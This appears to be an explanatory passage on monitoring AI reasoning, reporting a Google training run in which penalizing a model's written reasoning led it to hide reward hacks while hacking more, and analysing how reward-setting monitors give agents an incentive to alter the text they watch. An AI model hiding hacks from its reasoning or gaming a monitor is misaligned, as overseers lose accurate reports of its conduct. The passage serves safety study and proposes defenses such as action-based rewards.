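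Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During the run, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more common in the solutions. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

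If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, for example from 100 to 126, the model would have mentioned about 89 hacks in its reasoning at the start and about 80 at the end. A monitor that counted only the mentioned hacks would have reported a 10% drop even though hacking had increased.

This was one small run, and none of Google's production models came from it. But in a comparable run without access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacking about as often, which suggests that the penalty caused it to stop in the first run. Google cites the result as an example of why it doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

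The finding is most troubling for arrangements in which the monitor controls rewards. A monitor that bases rewards on the agent's written reasoning gives the agent an incentive to change the text the monitor relies on. The agent may learn to act differently, or only to write differently. In the model, the agent can't affect what the monitor sees, although it would gain by doing so. For example, a monitor that is free to set any reward penalizes the agent 0.4 per unit of masking if it sees a bias of 0.3, but rewards it 0.2 per unit if it sees none.

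Some models may also be better than others at controlling what they write. Cheng points out that Gemini models do better than OpenAI's on a benchmark of this ability, and that the benchmark didn't exist when Gemini 3.1 Pro was released, so nobody knew then how well that model could control its writing.

An engineer could reduce the danger by basing rewards on the agent's actions and using its reasoning only to decide which cases to investigate. If even that seems unreliable, a fixed cap has the advantage of not depending on anyone's assessment of the agent's bias, so the agent gains nothing by hiding that bias.
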